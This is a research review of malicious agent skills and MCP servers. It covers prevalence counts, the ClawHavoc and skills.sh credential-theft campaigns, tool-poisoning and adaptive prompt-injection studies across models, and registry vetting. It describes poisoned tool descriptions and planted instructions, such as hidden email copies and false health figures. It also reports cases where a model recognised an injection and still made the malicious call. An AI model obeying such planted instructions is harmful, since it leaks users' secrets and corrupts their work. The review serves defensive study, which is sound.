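
Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about 0.2% to more than 18%. The low estimates come from very large indexes of public code, while the high ones come from a single registry during an attack or from files that people sent to a malware scanner. The best-supported estimate for a skill picked at random from a large index is well below 1%.

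But people don't pick skills at random, and attackers have twice put large numbers of malicious skills in front of users, on ClawHub in early 2026 and on skills.sh that summer. Researchers know in detail what these skills were built to steal, but much less about how many people lost anything.

### The main counts

The best-known count is in *ClawHavoc* (2026), for which the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 among more than 10,700. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, from the security company Snyk, covers 3,984 skills from several marketplaces and confirms only 76 as malicious.

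Academic researchers have examined larger collections. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. In *MALSKILLS* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues ran their own detector on 150,108 skills and confirmed by hand 400 of the 620 it flagged. The antivirus company ESET had scanned almost 900,000 skills by May, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). The highest rate of malicious skills comes from VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), which covers skills submitted to its scanning service.

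| Counted by | Skills examined | Date | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Early February 2026 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 16 February 2026 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984 from major marketplaces | Early 2026 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from skills.rest and SkillsMP | January 2026 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues, *MALSKILLS* | 150,108 from seven registries | Published 2026 | 400 | 0.27% |
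| ESET | Almost 900,000 | May 2026 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted for scanning | Published October 2026 | 6,637 | 18.5% |

All these figures are for skills. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out MCP servers, so their rate says nothing about those.

### Flagged or confirmed

Much of the variation in estimates depends on how much proof researchers require. Liu and colleagues called a skill malicious if it did something like steal passwords or secretly send data out, and its code suggested this was deliberate. They narrowed their collection in three steps.

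1. They searched every skill for 14 warning signs, such as disguised code or hidden instructions, using fixed patterns and an AI model. This flagged 4,287 skills.
2. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated test environment that contained fake passwords and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers each reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157.

The first step alone would have given a rate of 4.4%, 27 times the final rate. The final rate is probably somewhat too low. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that showed no warning signs, and they stopped each test after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before doing harm would have passed.

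Some alarming percentages also combine malicious tools with carelessly written ones. Snyk found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills it examined, about seven times the share it confirmed as malicious. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) separates the two and gives passwords written into the code as an example of carelessness.

Intent can be hard to judge even after a close look. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that tried to open remote-control connections only within the local network, as someone testing in a lab might. But they also downloaded scripts that led to the theft of login keys and the installation of a cryptocurrency miner.

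### Which registry, and when

SkillsMP and skills.rest mostly list skills that their crawlers find in public GitHub repositories, so many of the skills' authors may never have tried to attract users. On ClawHub, publishers upload skills themselves, and The Hacker News reported that in early February anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could do so. An attacker has more reason to upload a skill to ClawHub than to leave it on GitHub and wait. Liu and colleagues also collected their sample in January, before Koi's audit.

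The VirusTotal figure covers only files submitted to the service, so it doesn't show how common malicious tools are in any registry. People are more likely to submit a file that worries them. The collection also includes repeated copies and a few demonstrations with harmless payloads.

A rising count of malicious skills can reflect a wider search rather than a growing threat. Between March and May, ESET's count rose from about 600 to over 3,000, but the number of skills it scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

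### A few attackers account for most of the cases

Of the 341 malicious skills Koi found on ClawHub, 335 appear to belong to a single campaign. Excluding those, six of the remaining 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.24%. *MALSKILLS* found a similar rate, 0.27%, after removing duplicates. The 12% figure is accurate for the registry at that time, but it mostly reflects one campaign that published hundreds of near-copies of the same malicious skill.

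A few accounts also produced most of the malicious skills in the other collections. One attacker produced 54.1% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, mainly by imitating well-known brands. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing platforms for *MalSkillBench*, and 81% came from two accounts. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* reports that the security company Acronis traced 575 malicious ClawHub skills to 13 accounts, two of which had published over 92% of them. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* repeated this count in November 2026.

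Many of these reports probably include the same skills, so adding their numbers together would be a mistake. Acronis attributes 334 skills to an account called hightower6eu, and VirusTotal had already found 314 from the same account in February. Guo and colleagues note that the fake program in their samples was often a variant of "openclaw-agent", the name used in the campaign Koi found.

### ClawHavoc

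Koi named this campaign ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had been using an OpenClaw agent for security work. After the question arose of who was vetting the skills the agent installed, he and the agent audited the whole registry, and he then checked every finding.

The skills looked like tools that OpenClaw users were likely to want. Over a hundred were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, and others as tools for summarising YouTube videos or following share prices. Seventeen supposedly connected an agent to Gmail and Google's other office tools, and the firm might install a skill like that to handle its receipts. Another 29 used misspellings or variants of ClawHub's name.

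The attack relied on a fake setup step.

1. The skill's professional-looking documentation had a "Prerequisites" section, which said that the skill needed a separate program to work.
2. On Windows, the user had to download that program from GitHub in a password-protected archive. The password, printed in the instructions, kept antivirus scanners from looking inside. The program recorded keystrokes and could capture passwords and API keys.
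3. On a Mac, the user had to copy a command from a text-sharing site and run it. The readable part showed an official-looking address, while a disguised part contacted the attackers' server.
4. That server sent a script, which downloaded and started Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can buy on Telegram for $500–1,000 a month.

Atomic Stealer collects the passwords stored on a Mac and in its browsers, the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram chats, and files from the desktop and documents folders. If the firm's bookkeeper had followed the instructions, the attackers could have taken the expense website's password from the browser and any bank statements saved on the desktop.

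The skill files contained almost no code. When VirusTotal examined one called "Yahoo Finance", no antivirus engine flagged it, although 16 engines flagged the program that Mac users ended up downloading.

Six of the malicious skills that Koi found used other methods. Two searched a prediction market as advertised, but each search also gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. A third posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's settings file, where users keep their keys, to an outside address.

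The evidence for the campaign is strong because several companies' findings match. Koi and VirusTotal published identical fingerprints for the final Mac program. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* and Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* both include the server address that Koi found. Bitdefender classed about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first week of February as malicious, a higher rate than Koi's but of the same order of magnitude.

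### How ClawHub responded

Koi sent ClawHub the full list of skills for removal, but its report gives no date for their removal. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, first added a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub hid any skill with more than three reports. He then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every published skill and rescan it daily, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*.

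Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) states that at least eight skills the company had confirmed as malicious were still on ClawHub when the report was published. Attackers also adapted to the scans. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes 37 skills from one account whose harmful part was on other websites, out of ClawHub's reach. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

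Unit 42 found five malicious skills that got through scanning, far fewer than the 824 Koi had counted in February. This suggests that scanning made crude mass campaigns harder, though Unit 42 may have missed some skills.

### The skills.sh campaign

On skills.sh, a registry owned by the web-hosting company Vercel, attackers copied existing skills under look-alike names and left the copies harmless while people installed them. Later they added instructions that made the agent do the stealing, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to run a suspicious command.

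According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the altered skills told agents to collect login keys for other computers, passwords for cloud services and databases, and the tokens that programmers use to publish code. The agent then sent these to the attackers, along with details of the computer. An attacker with a publishing token could tamper with software that other people use.

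Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the security company found the campaign. While preparing a conference talk, its researchers ran a large batch of skills in a contained environment to see what they did. Late on 1 August 2026, they noticed a family of malicious skills on the registry's list of trending skills. In the tests, these skills collected passwords and keys, and the attackers' servers were still active.

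An archived copy of the registry's site shows that the skills were already trending on 11 July, three weeks earlier. The harmful version may have been available for only part of that time, since the attackers altered the skills after they became popular. Even so, defenders were much faster to catch paperclip-ai, spotting it within an hour after the same attackers uploaded it on 20 July.

When Zenity found the family, its install counters totaled more than 1.7 million. Both TechRadar and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* warn that this figure counts installs rather than people. Someone who installed three of the skills on two computers would add six to it. It also doesn't show how many copies received the harmful instructions or ran them. Zenity could not say how many people the campaign had harmed.

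Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills after Zenity reported them. This stopped new installs, but people who had already installed the skills had to find and delete their copies themselves.

### Malicious MCP servers

The clearest case of an MCP server becoming malicious is postmark-mcp, the email tool that began copying messages to an attacker after an update. The attacker needed no malware or stolen password, because users had given the tool their email to send. If the firm had used it to tell employees about payments, the attacker would have received a copy of each notice. Removing the tool would have stopped the copying, but the firm couldn't have recovered the messages already copied.

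Other attackers use the label "MCP server" only as bait. Island's *AgentBaiting* describes a campaign of about 800 fake skills and MCP servers that delivered malware. The attackers had spent years disguising malware as useful GitHub projects, and they did the same with agent tools when these became popular. Some of the fakes also gained exposure through public registries.

In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found the attackers' projects on their own while searching for a tool. An agent could then give the user the attackers' installation instructions as if they were ordinary documentation. If the bookkeeper asked the firm's agent to find a receipt reader, a malicious one might therefore be recommended by a source the bookkeeper trusted.

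### What stays on the computer

A malicious skill can take a lot of work to clean up, as the TrojanPony campaign shows. The security company AIR Security says the campaign has run since July. According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, the attackers copy well-known skills and add words like "improved" to their names. The copies mostly work as users expect, but on Windows they also install a password stealer. It schedules itself to run again after a restart and sets Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore certain files.

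AIR Security advises anyone who has run one of these skills to reinstall everything on the computer, then change all important passwords from a different, clean computer. For a firm of ten people without technical staff, this could easily cost more than the agent saved on expense claims.

On 26 November the researchers counted 487 public code repositories that contained the malware. Hundreds were copies of skills, but the total also included infected AI apps, a fake version of the game GTA 6, and 20 repositories belonging to a developer whose access token the attackers had stolen. One infected skill was still listed in a public directory, where it had passed three automated security checks.

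### What the security companies have to gain

Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products. These companies benefit when readers are worried, and they can choose which numbers to put in a headline. Koi's report ends with an advertisement for its products, including a skill that checks other skills against Koi's list. Zenity (2026) announced its findings alongside AI Total, a free scanning service.

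This is a better reason to doubt their percentages than their cases. Koi published the names of all 341 skills, the server addresses and the file fingerprints, so a competitor could have exposed an invented campaign within a day. A figure like 1.7 million installs is harder to check and easier to misread.

The academic counts have weaknesses too. Liu and colleagues treat the removal of all 157 reported skills as independent confirmation, but a registry may well remove anything a university team reports. The 400 cases in *MALSKILLS* rest on manual review by the team that built the detector, and the registries had not yet confirmed them when the paper came out. Academic authors also want their detectors to look useful. The main advantage of the academic papers is that they describe each step from flagging a skill to confirming it, so readers can see what the counts mean.

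### Measured and inferred harm

Researchers have observed what many of these skills do on test computers. Liu and colleagues planted fake passwords and watched for skills that sent them out, and Zenity's tests recorded the theft as it happened. Analysts have also taken apart the programs that ClawHavoc installed. Counts of malicious skills on a registry on a given day are also measurements, though they depend on the definition of "malicious" used.

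The harm to users is mostly inferred from these tests. Koi counted malicious skills, not infected computers, and Zenity had only install counters. Neither reports how much money the attackers took or how many of the stolen passwords they used. People very probably lost passwords and cryptocurrency, since the ClawHavoc skills were public and led to working malware, but the total could be anywhere from modest to very large.

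The inference is less certain for skills that rely on instructions alone. VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of its 6,637 malicious skills, because the harmful part was in plain language. One skill for writing sales emails contained an instruction to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Another, for looking up health statistics, contained an instruction to always report zero malaria in Nigeria.

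Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no prompt injection among their 703 skills. The two teams probably classified similar skills differently. An instruction to download and run a fake prerequisite contains no malicious code, but Guo's team put such instructions in a separate category, which made up 86.3% of their collection.

Malware such as Atomic Stealer works on any compatible computer once someone starts it, but an instruction about malaria figures does harm only if the model follows it.

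## Do agents notice when a tool works against them?

Agents often don't notice, although the best recent models seldom follow a malicious tool's instructions. In a 2026 test of 18 models, attacks through poisoned tools succeeded in 23% of cases. The rate ranged from 0.4% to almost 50% depending on the model, while the framework around the model usually made little difference. Many agents that were not compromised gave no sign of having recognised an attack.

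### A test in which the tools really ran

Earlier tests mostly recorded which tool a model asked for. Shaikh and Montaruli let the calls run and set up their own server to record whether stolen data arrived. They tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 setups (11 frameworks and, for comparison, a direct connection to the model's API), for a total of 9,720 combinations.

1. The researchers put a file with a made-up secret in the agent's working folder.
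2. They connected the agent to an honest MCP server, with tools for handling files and sending web requests, and to a malicious one. In 26 scenarios the attack was in a tool's description.
3. They gave the agent a harmless task.
4. They logged the agent's calls and any request that reached their recording server.

The firm's agent would be in much the same position if one of its tools were poisoned, with its saved passwords in place of the secret.

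Attacks achieved what the researchers counted as success in 2,113 of the 9,215 test cases with a verdict, an attack success rate of 22.9%. But the evidence for those successes varied.

| What the researchers observed | Cases | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached their server | 255 | 12.1% |
| A request reached their server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent made a call that served the attack, but nothing reached their server | 1,371 | 64.9% |

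The secret therefore verifiably arrived in fewer than 3% of the cases with a verdict. That figure understates the danger, because a real attacker would control the malicious server's tools and could keep whatever the agent put in a call to them. The agent called one of these tools in 1,067 of the 1,371 cases in the last row, but the tool only recorded the call and sent nothing on.

The overall rate leaves out 505 combinations. The researchers skipped 268, mostly because some frameworks couldn't run GPT-5.5, and another 237 ended in errors. Counting every error as a failed attack would lower the rate to 22.4%, and counting them all as successful attacks would raise it to 24.9%. The errors matter more for Claude Fable 5, because in about 70 of its cases a content filter stopped the exchange before the model produced anything, so both the attack and the user's task failed.

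Instructions in readable text worked better than technically disguised ones. Instructions in invisible characters failed in all 209 cases, while instructions in Chinese or German presented as a compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time.

### Why resistance seems to come from the model

The results differed enormously between models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
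| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

By contrast, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 frameworks. These nine include the direct connection, which serves as the no-framework baseline, at 25.3%. Attacks succeeded about as often in the other eight, which suggests that those frameworks contain no effective defence. This fits their code, which passes tool descriptions to the model unchecked.

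The remaining three frameworks stood out for reasons unrelated to recognising an attack. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls its models requested. In smolagents (34.4%), the model uses tools by writing code, and the researchers think this bypasses safety training based on the usual format.

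A typical model's success rate differed by about 10 percentage points between the best and worst of the nine similar frameworks, and Llama 4 Maverick's differed by 36.5 points. A developer who has already chosen a model could therefore still benefit from testing it in several frameworks.

Huang and colleagues tested seven finished client applications, six of them running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and attacks that worked in some failed in others. The test shows that an application can add protection that the frameworks lack. Two of the seven checked the information a server sent about its tools before passing it to the model. The researchers also argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but they hardly varied the model, so their test can't show which matters more.

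It is less clear why some models resist so much better. Anthropic's newer models did better than its older ones, but attacks succeeded twice as often on Mistral Large 3 as on its predecessor, so newer models aren't always safer. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each developer invests in safety training. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

A model can also have a low rate because it fails to call tools. DeepSeek-R1's rate was only 3.6%, and it scored exactly the same in all nine similar frameworks, which could mean that it rarely managed to call any tools in them. The researchers didn't measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so their results can't show whether this was the cause.

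Much of the firm's protection depends on a model that the agent's developer may have chosen for its price. The model's provider may also update it, which could make it more or less resistant without the firm knowing.

### The vendors' replies

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all of them.

The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that the application running the agent should review tool calls. LangChain received two of the reports. It replied to one that its library passes on information from the server unchanged and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation", and it closed the other because the software was working as intended. Microsoft pointed out that an attacker must already control an MCP server, and that its AutoGen framework's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset,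 which makes Haystack, expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside API, but it promised to explain this more clearly in its documentation.

Each reply is defensible on its own. A library that passes text along cannot easily distinguish a malicious instruction from a forceful but honest one. But Microsoft's condition is easy to meet through an open registry, and the person who reviews a call may see only part of it. If every vendor leaves the checking to someone else, it falls to operators like the firm, who are the least able to do it.

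### Noticing is different from resisting

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the tool's poisoned description. An operator would learn from such a refusal that it has a tool to remove. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in 453 cases but explicitly refused in only 17 of them. When an agent resists an attack without saying so, the operator has no reason to remove the tool, so it is still there for the agent's next task.

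Agents that notice an attack don't always resist it either. In four of the ten cases where an attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway. Four cases are too few to explain the behaviour, but a monitor that read only the model's comments would have recorded all four as successful defences.

Models have also done badly at noticing malicious code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) created 371 malicious samples by hiding harmful code in eight popular GitHub projects. They converted each one to text, presented it to an agent as something it had found online, and asked the agent to turn it into an MCP tool. GPT-4o refused one of the 371. Qwen3-235B, the most cautious of the six models, refused 27, or about 7%.

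The agents did much better when the researchers told them to assess a project's safety first and refuse if it was unsafe. Qwen3-235B then refused 69% of the malicious projects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 68.5%, up from 2.7%, though almost a third still got through. So these models could recognise much of the malicious code but usually didn't look for it. All six models tested are now old, and newer ones may look without being told.

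### Why earlier success rates aren't comparable

The best-known earlier test, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), used 353 genuine tools from 45 real MCP servers to build 1,348 test cases. Each case added a poisoned tool to a server's list. The tool's description contained instructions to misuse one of the genuine tools, for example to read a private key before creating a file. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and no model refused in more than 3% of cases.

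The most effective attacks, which succeeded in 46.7% of cases, changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. The agent still appeared to be doing its job, as the firm's agent would if it paid the right amount to the wrong account.

In *MCPTox*, more capable models were often easier to attack, perhaps because they followed instructions better. The attack success rate on Qwen3-8b rose from 14.0% to 41.8% when its step-by-step reasoning was switched on. But the rates for Anthropic's latest models in 2026 were low, so greater capability doesn't have to make a model more vulnerable.

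*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of poisoned tool descriptions. One model wrote a description, a second tested whether it worked, a third checked whether it looked malicious, and the first then revised it. The success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 48.2% with the handwritten descriptions in *MCPTox* to 84.2%, but on DeepSeek-R1 it rose only from 66.0% to 66.7%.

These rates are higher than the 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, but each study counted something different.

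| Study | What counted as success | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *MCPTox* | The model requested a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action | 72.8% (o1-mini) |
| *MCP-ITP* | The model called the genuine tool the attacker had targeted, and the poisoned tool stayed unused | 84.2% (GPT-3.5-turbo) |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | The agent made a call that served the attack, or a request reached the researchers' server | 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro) |

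*MCPTox* counted an attack as failed if the agent called the poisoned tool itself, because that call would be easier to spot. Shaikh and Montaruli counted calls to the malicious server's tools as successes, and these make up about half of their total. But they required the agent to make the call, whereas *MCPTox* only required the model to ask for it. The attacks and the surrounding software also differed. Together, these differences can affect results considerably. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in *MCPTox* and 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's 2026 study.

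### What a 0.4% risk adds up to

Suppose that each time an agent works with a poisoned tool loaded, the attack has a 0.4% chance of success, and that each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that 100 attacks all fail is 0.996 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 67%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

This is the risk from 100 encounters with malicious tools, not from 100 ordinary tasks. A careful firm may never have such an encounter, but a company that runs thousands of agents could have many.

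The 0.4% is uncertain because it rests on two successes. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 465 independent cases would find two or fewer successes about one time in six. At that rate, the risk over 100 encounters would be 63%.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, because a model that has ignored an instruction once will probably ignore the same words again. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested this on a very small open model. It estimated that at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time if each attempt were different, but only 93.6% of the time if all ten used the same text.

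Results for Anthropic's models on prompt injection tests by the security company Gray Swan suggest the same. The table compares the measured success rates with those expected from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent. The measurements come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

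| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The simple calculation may thus overstate the risk to one firm that encounters the same poisoned tool repeatedly. But the same dependence means an attack that works on one agent will probably work on others that use the same model, so the harm may reach many operators at once.

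Attacks that succeed against one model can also work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time.

An attack success rate measured in one setting may not apply in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. With safeguards, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Newer models appear to be much more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser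 scenarios.

### Attackers who adapt

Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model on the same 45 scenarios, which they based on published techniques. A model may have met similar attacks in training, so its low rate may not hold for new attacks. A real attacker can also revise an attack until it works.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how revising the text of an attack affected its success against seven models that were using web pages. The original attacks succeeded on 0.5–4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text over up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79–95% for the other five. Part of the increase comes from having more attempts.

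Getting an agent to change something was harder than corrupting its answer. On Claude Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded on 8% of tasks where the aim was to change something and 41% of those where the aim was to corrupt the answer. An attacker might therefore find it easier to make the firm's agent report a wrong total than send a payment.

Attackers can automate the revision too. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had teams of AI agents search for effective wording and share notes. This worked even against models that had resisted nearly all the human-written attacks in a public competition. The attacks succeeded more often against every target model when the attacking agents ran on a more capable model, so a model that is safe today may become easier to attack even if it doesn't change.

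The researchers deliberately chose harmless goals for their attacks, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutoring session to record someone's vital signs. They wanted to test whether a model follows a stranger's instructions at all. A model that obeys a harmless instruction might still refuse to steal a password.

Attackers do best when they tune malicious tools on the same model the victim uses. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised malicious tools in two stages, first so that agents would choose them and then so that the tools' output would mislead the agents. The attacks aimed to steal information, make unauthorised changes and disrupt the agent's reasoning. They succeeded 74.4% of the time on average against GLM-4.6, the model used for tuning. On four other models, the same tools succeeded only 24.5% of the time.

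How vulnerable GPT-5 appears depends on what a study counts. Agents running on it called the malicious tools in 65–76% of tasks, but the tools never got them to hand over information or make unauthorised changes. The tools did derail the agents' reasoning in 22% of tasks.

Some of the tools in *A2M* were designed to waste the operator's money by drawing the agent into long, pointless work. They multiplied the cost of a task by 32 on GLM-4.6 and by 2.7 on average on the other models. A test that checks only for stolen secrets would miss this, and the operator might not find out until the bill arrived.

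## Can tools be vetted before agents install them?

Some models still follow a malicious tool's instructions, so it is safer to keep such tools away from agents. Registries can check the tools people publish, and operators can check the tools their agents install. A good check catches most crude attacks, and a skill that passes is much safer than one nobody has checked. But researchers in Hong Kong got disguised malicious skills past most of the scanners they tried, and no check before installation can catch changes a tool's author makes later.

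### What four registries require

| Registry | Who looks for malicious functions | What happens to a malicious tool |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Three outside scanners and ClawHub's own system | ClawHub can block, hide or remove it and ban the publisher |
| skills.sh | Three security companies | It disappears from search but stays available at its own address, with a warning |
| Official MCP registry | Nobody at the registry, which relies on code libraries and marketplaces | Maintainers mark the entry as deleted |
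| Anthropic's Connectors Directory | An automatic scan for breaches of the directory's rules | It loses its place in the directory |

ClawHub requires little information about a publisher's identity, but it has detailed rules about content. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans disguised installation commands, undeclared requests for passwords, and tools that spend money without clear human approval. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, reviews a skill's files along with findings from three outside scanners, SkillSpector, A.I.G and VirusTotal. It mainly checks whether the skill's name, description and requested powers match its contents.

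ClawHub gives each skill a risk level and a separate audit status. The risk level shows how much the skill could do if it worked as intended, so a legitimate skill that publishes posts for its user can be rated medium risk. The audit status indicates how users should respond to the audit. OpenClaw calls the audits strong signals of safety but not a guarantee.

Any signed-in user can report a published skill, and ClawHub can hide it during a review. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* adds that ClawHub checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. If the signs are strong enough and persist after a warning, ClawHub may act against the account automatically.

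The companies Gen, Socket and Snyk audit skills on skills.sh, and the installer shows their results before it adds a skill, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. In skills.sh's *socket-scan* (2026), Snyk's scanner failed a skill published by Socket itself. The skill's example commands contained what looked like a complete API token, and the skill downloaded outside software while running. Both are risky, but neither shows malice, and a user who saw only "Fail" couldn't tell whether the skill was risky or malicious.

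The official MCP registry has the strictest identity check of the four and does the least scanning. It stores only entries that point to tools hosted elsewhere. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. Vaquill AI, which lists a server there, reports a further check for packages on npm, a large library of JavaScript code. The package must name its registry entry, so a stranger can't claim someone else's code.

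Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but leave up servers with known security weaknesses. They don't seem to enforce even the rule against broken servers very strictly, since 150 of the 400 servers Afsar drew at random never started, though some might have worked on a differently configured computer.

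Anthropic's directory lists MCP servers, which it calls connectors, for use with Claude. Its written rules (Anthropic, 2026) would exclude many of the attacks described so far, because they forbid hidden instructions, interference with other tools, and directions to fetch further instructions from outside sources. They also normally exclude tools that transfer money, so the firm couldn't expect to find a payment tool there.

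Enforcement is lighter than the rules suggest. By default, a connector that passes the automatic scan appears with a "Community" label. Anthropic may then select connectors that look especially useful to Claude's users, and its reviewers try every tool in a connector before labeling it "Verified". Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit" and that a developer can change the tools afterwards. The directory also doesn't require publishers to pass the technical test of domain ownership that the open registry uses.

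Developers must label each tool according to whether it only reads data or can also change or delete it, and reviewers check these labels. Anthropic says Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user each time, so if reviewers miss a false label, a dangerous action could run without the user's approval.

### Checks that read a skill's files

A pattern rule searches a skill's files for specific text or code, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. It is fast, takes little compute, and gives the same result every time. But a match only shows that the text is there. Legitimate tools also run commands and read passwords, so a strict rule flags many of them, while a lenient one misses attacks.

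*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested SkillSpector, one of the scanners ClawHub uses, on its own at its default setting. SkillSpector caught 10.5% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The ClawHavoc skills showed that antivirus products have a related weakness. VirusTotal wrote that "the malware is the workflow" in one of them.

A language model can read a skill's instructions and judge whether they make sense for its purpose. On the same skills, GPT-5.5 caught 72.1% of the malicious ones with the same 0.7% rate of false alarms. With eight labelled examples, it caught 87.9%, but false alarms rose to 2.5%. The researchers also trained their own detector, a much smaller model, on several thousand labelled skills. It caught 95.6% with 3.3% false alarms, even though the attacks were structured differently from those in its training data.

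The small model did much worse on harmless skills from unfamiliar collections, wrongly flagging 36% of them. In one collection, harmless and malicious skills differed only in the commands they contained. The model flagged all 90 harmless versions, while GPT-5.5 flagged none. The test may exaggerate the problem, because that collection came from a template and the other harmless skills described security tools. Still, a registry receives unfamiliar skills every day, so 3.3% is probably too optimistic.

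The detectors in that comparison were given only a skill's main instruction file, so they could miss a malicious script in the same folder. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines the whole folder. Ordinary programs first collect every sensitive action in the instructions and scripts. A small language model then reads the skill's description, infers which abilities the task should need, and judges whether the task explains the actions. For example, network access makes sense for a skill that installs software on a server, but a skill that formats documents would need a reason for it.

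This method scored 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks, measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1. On a third benchmark, built around the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed in public registries, it scored 0.807. It still outperformed the other methods tested, but the lower score suggests that results on the easier benchmarks overstate how well it would work in a registry.

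### What happened when researchers disguised malicious skills

An attacker can read a published scanner's rules and revise a skill until it passes. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight scanners stand up to this, using 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub. Each skill was disguised in two ways that kept its harmful function. Two of the scanners were expensive to run, so they received a random sample of 100 skills.

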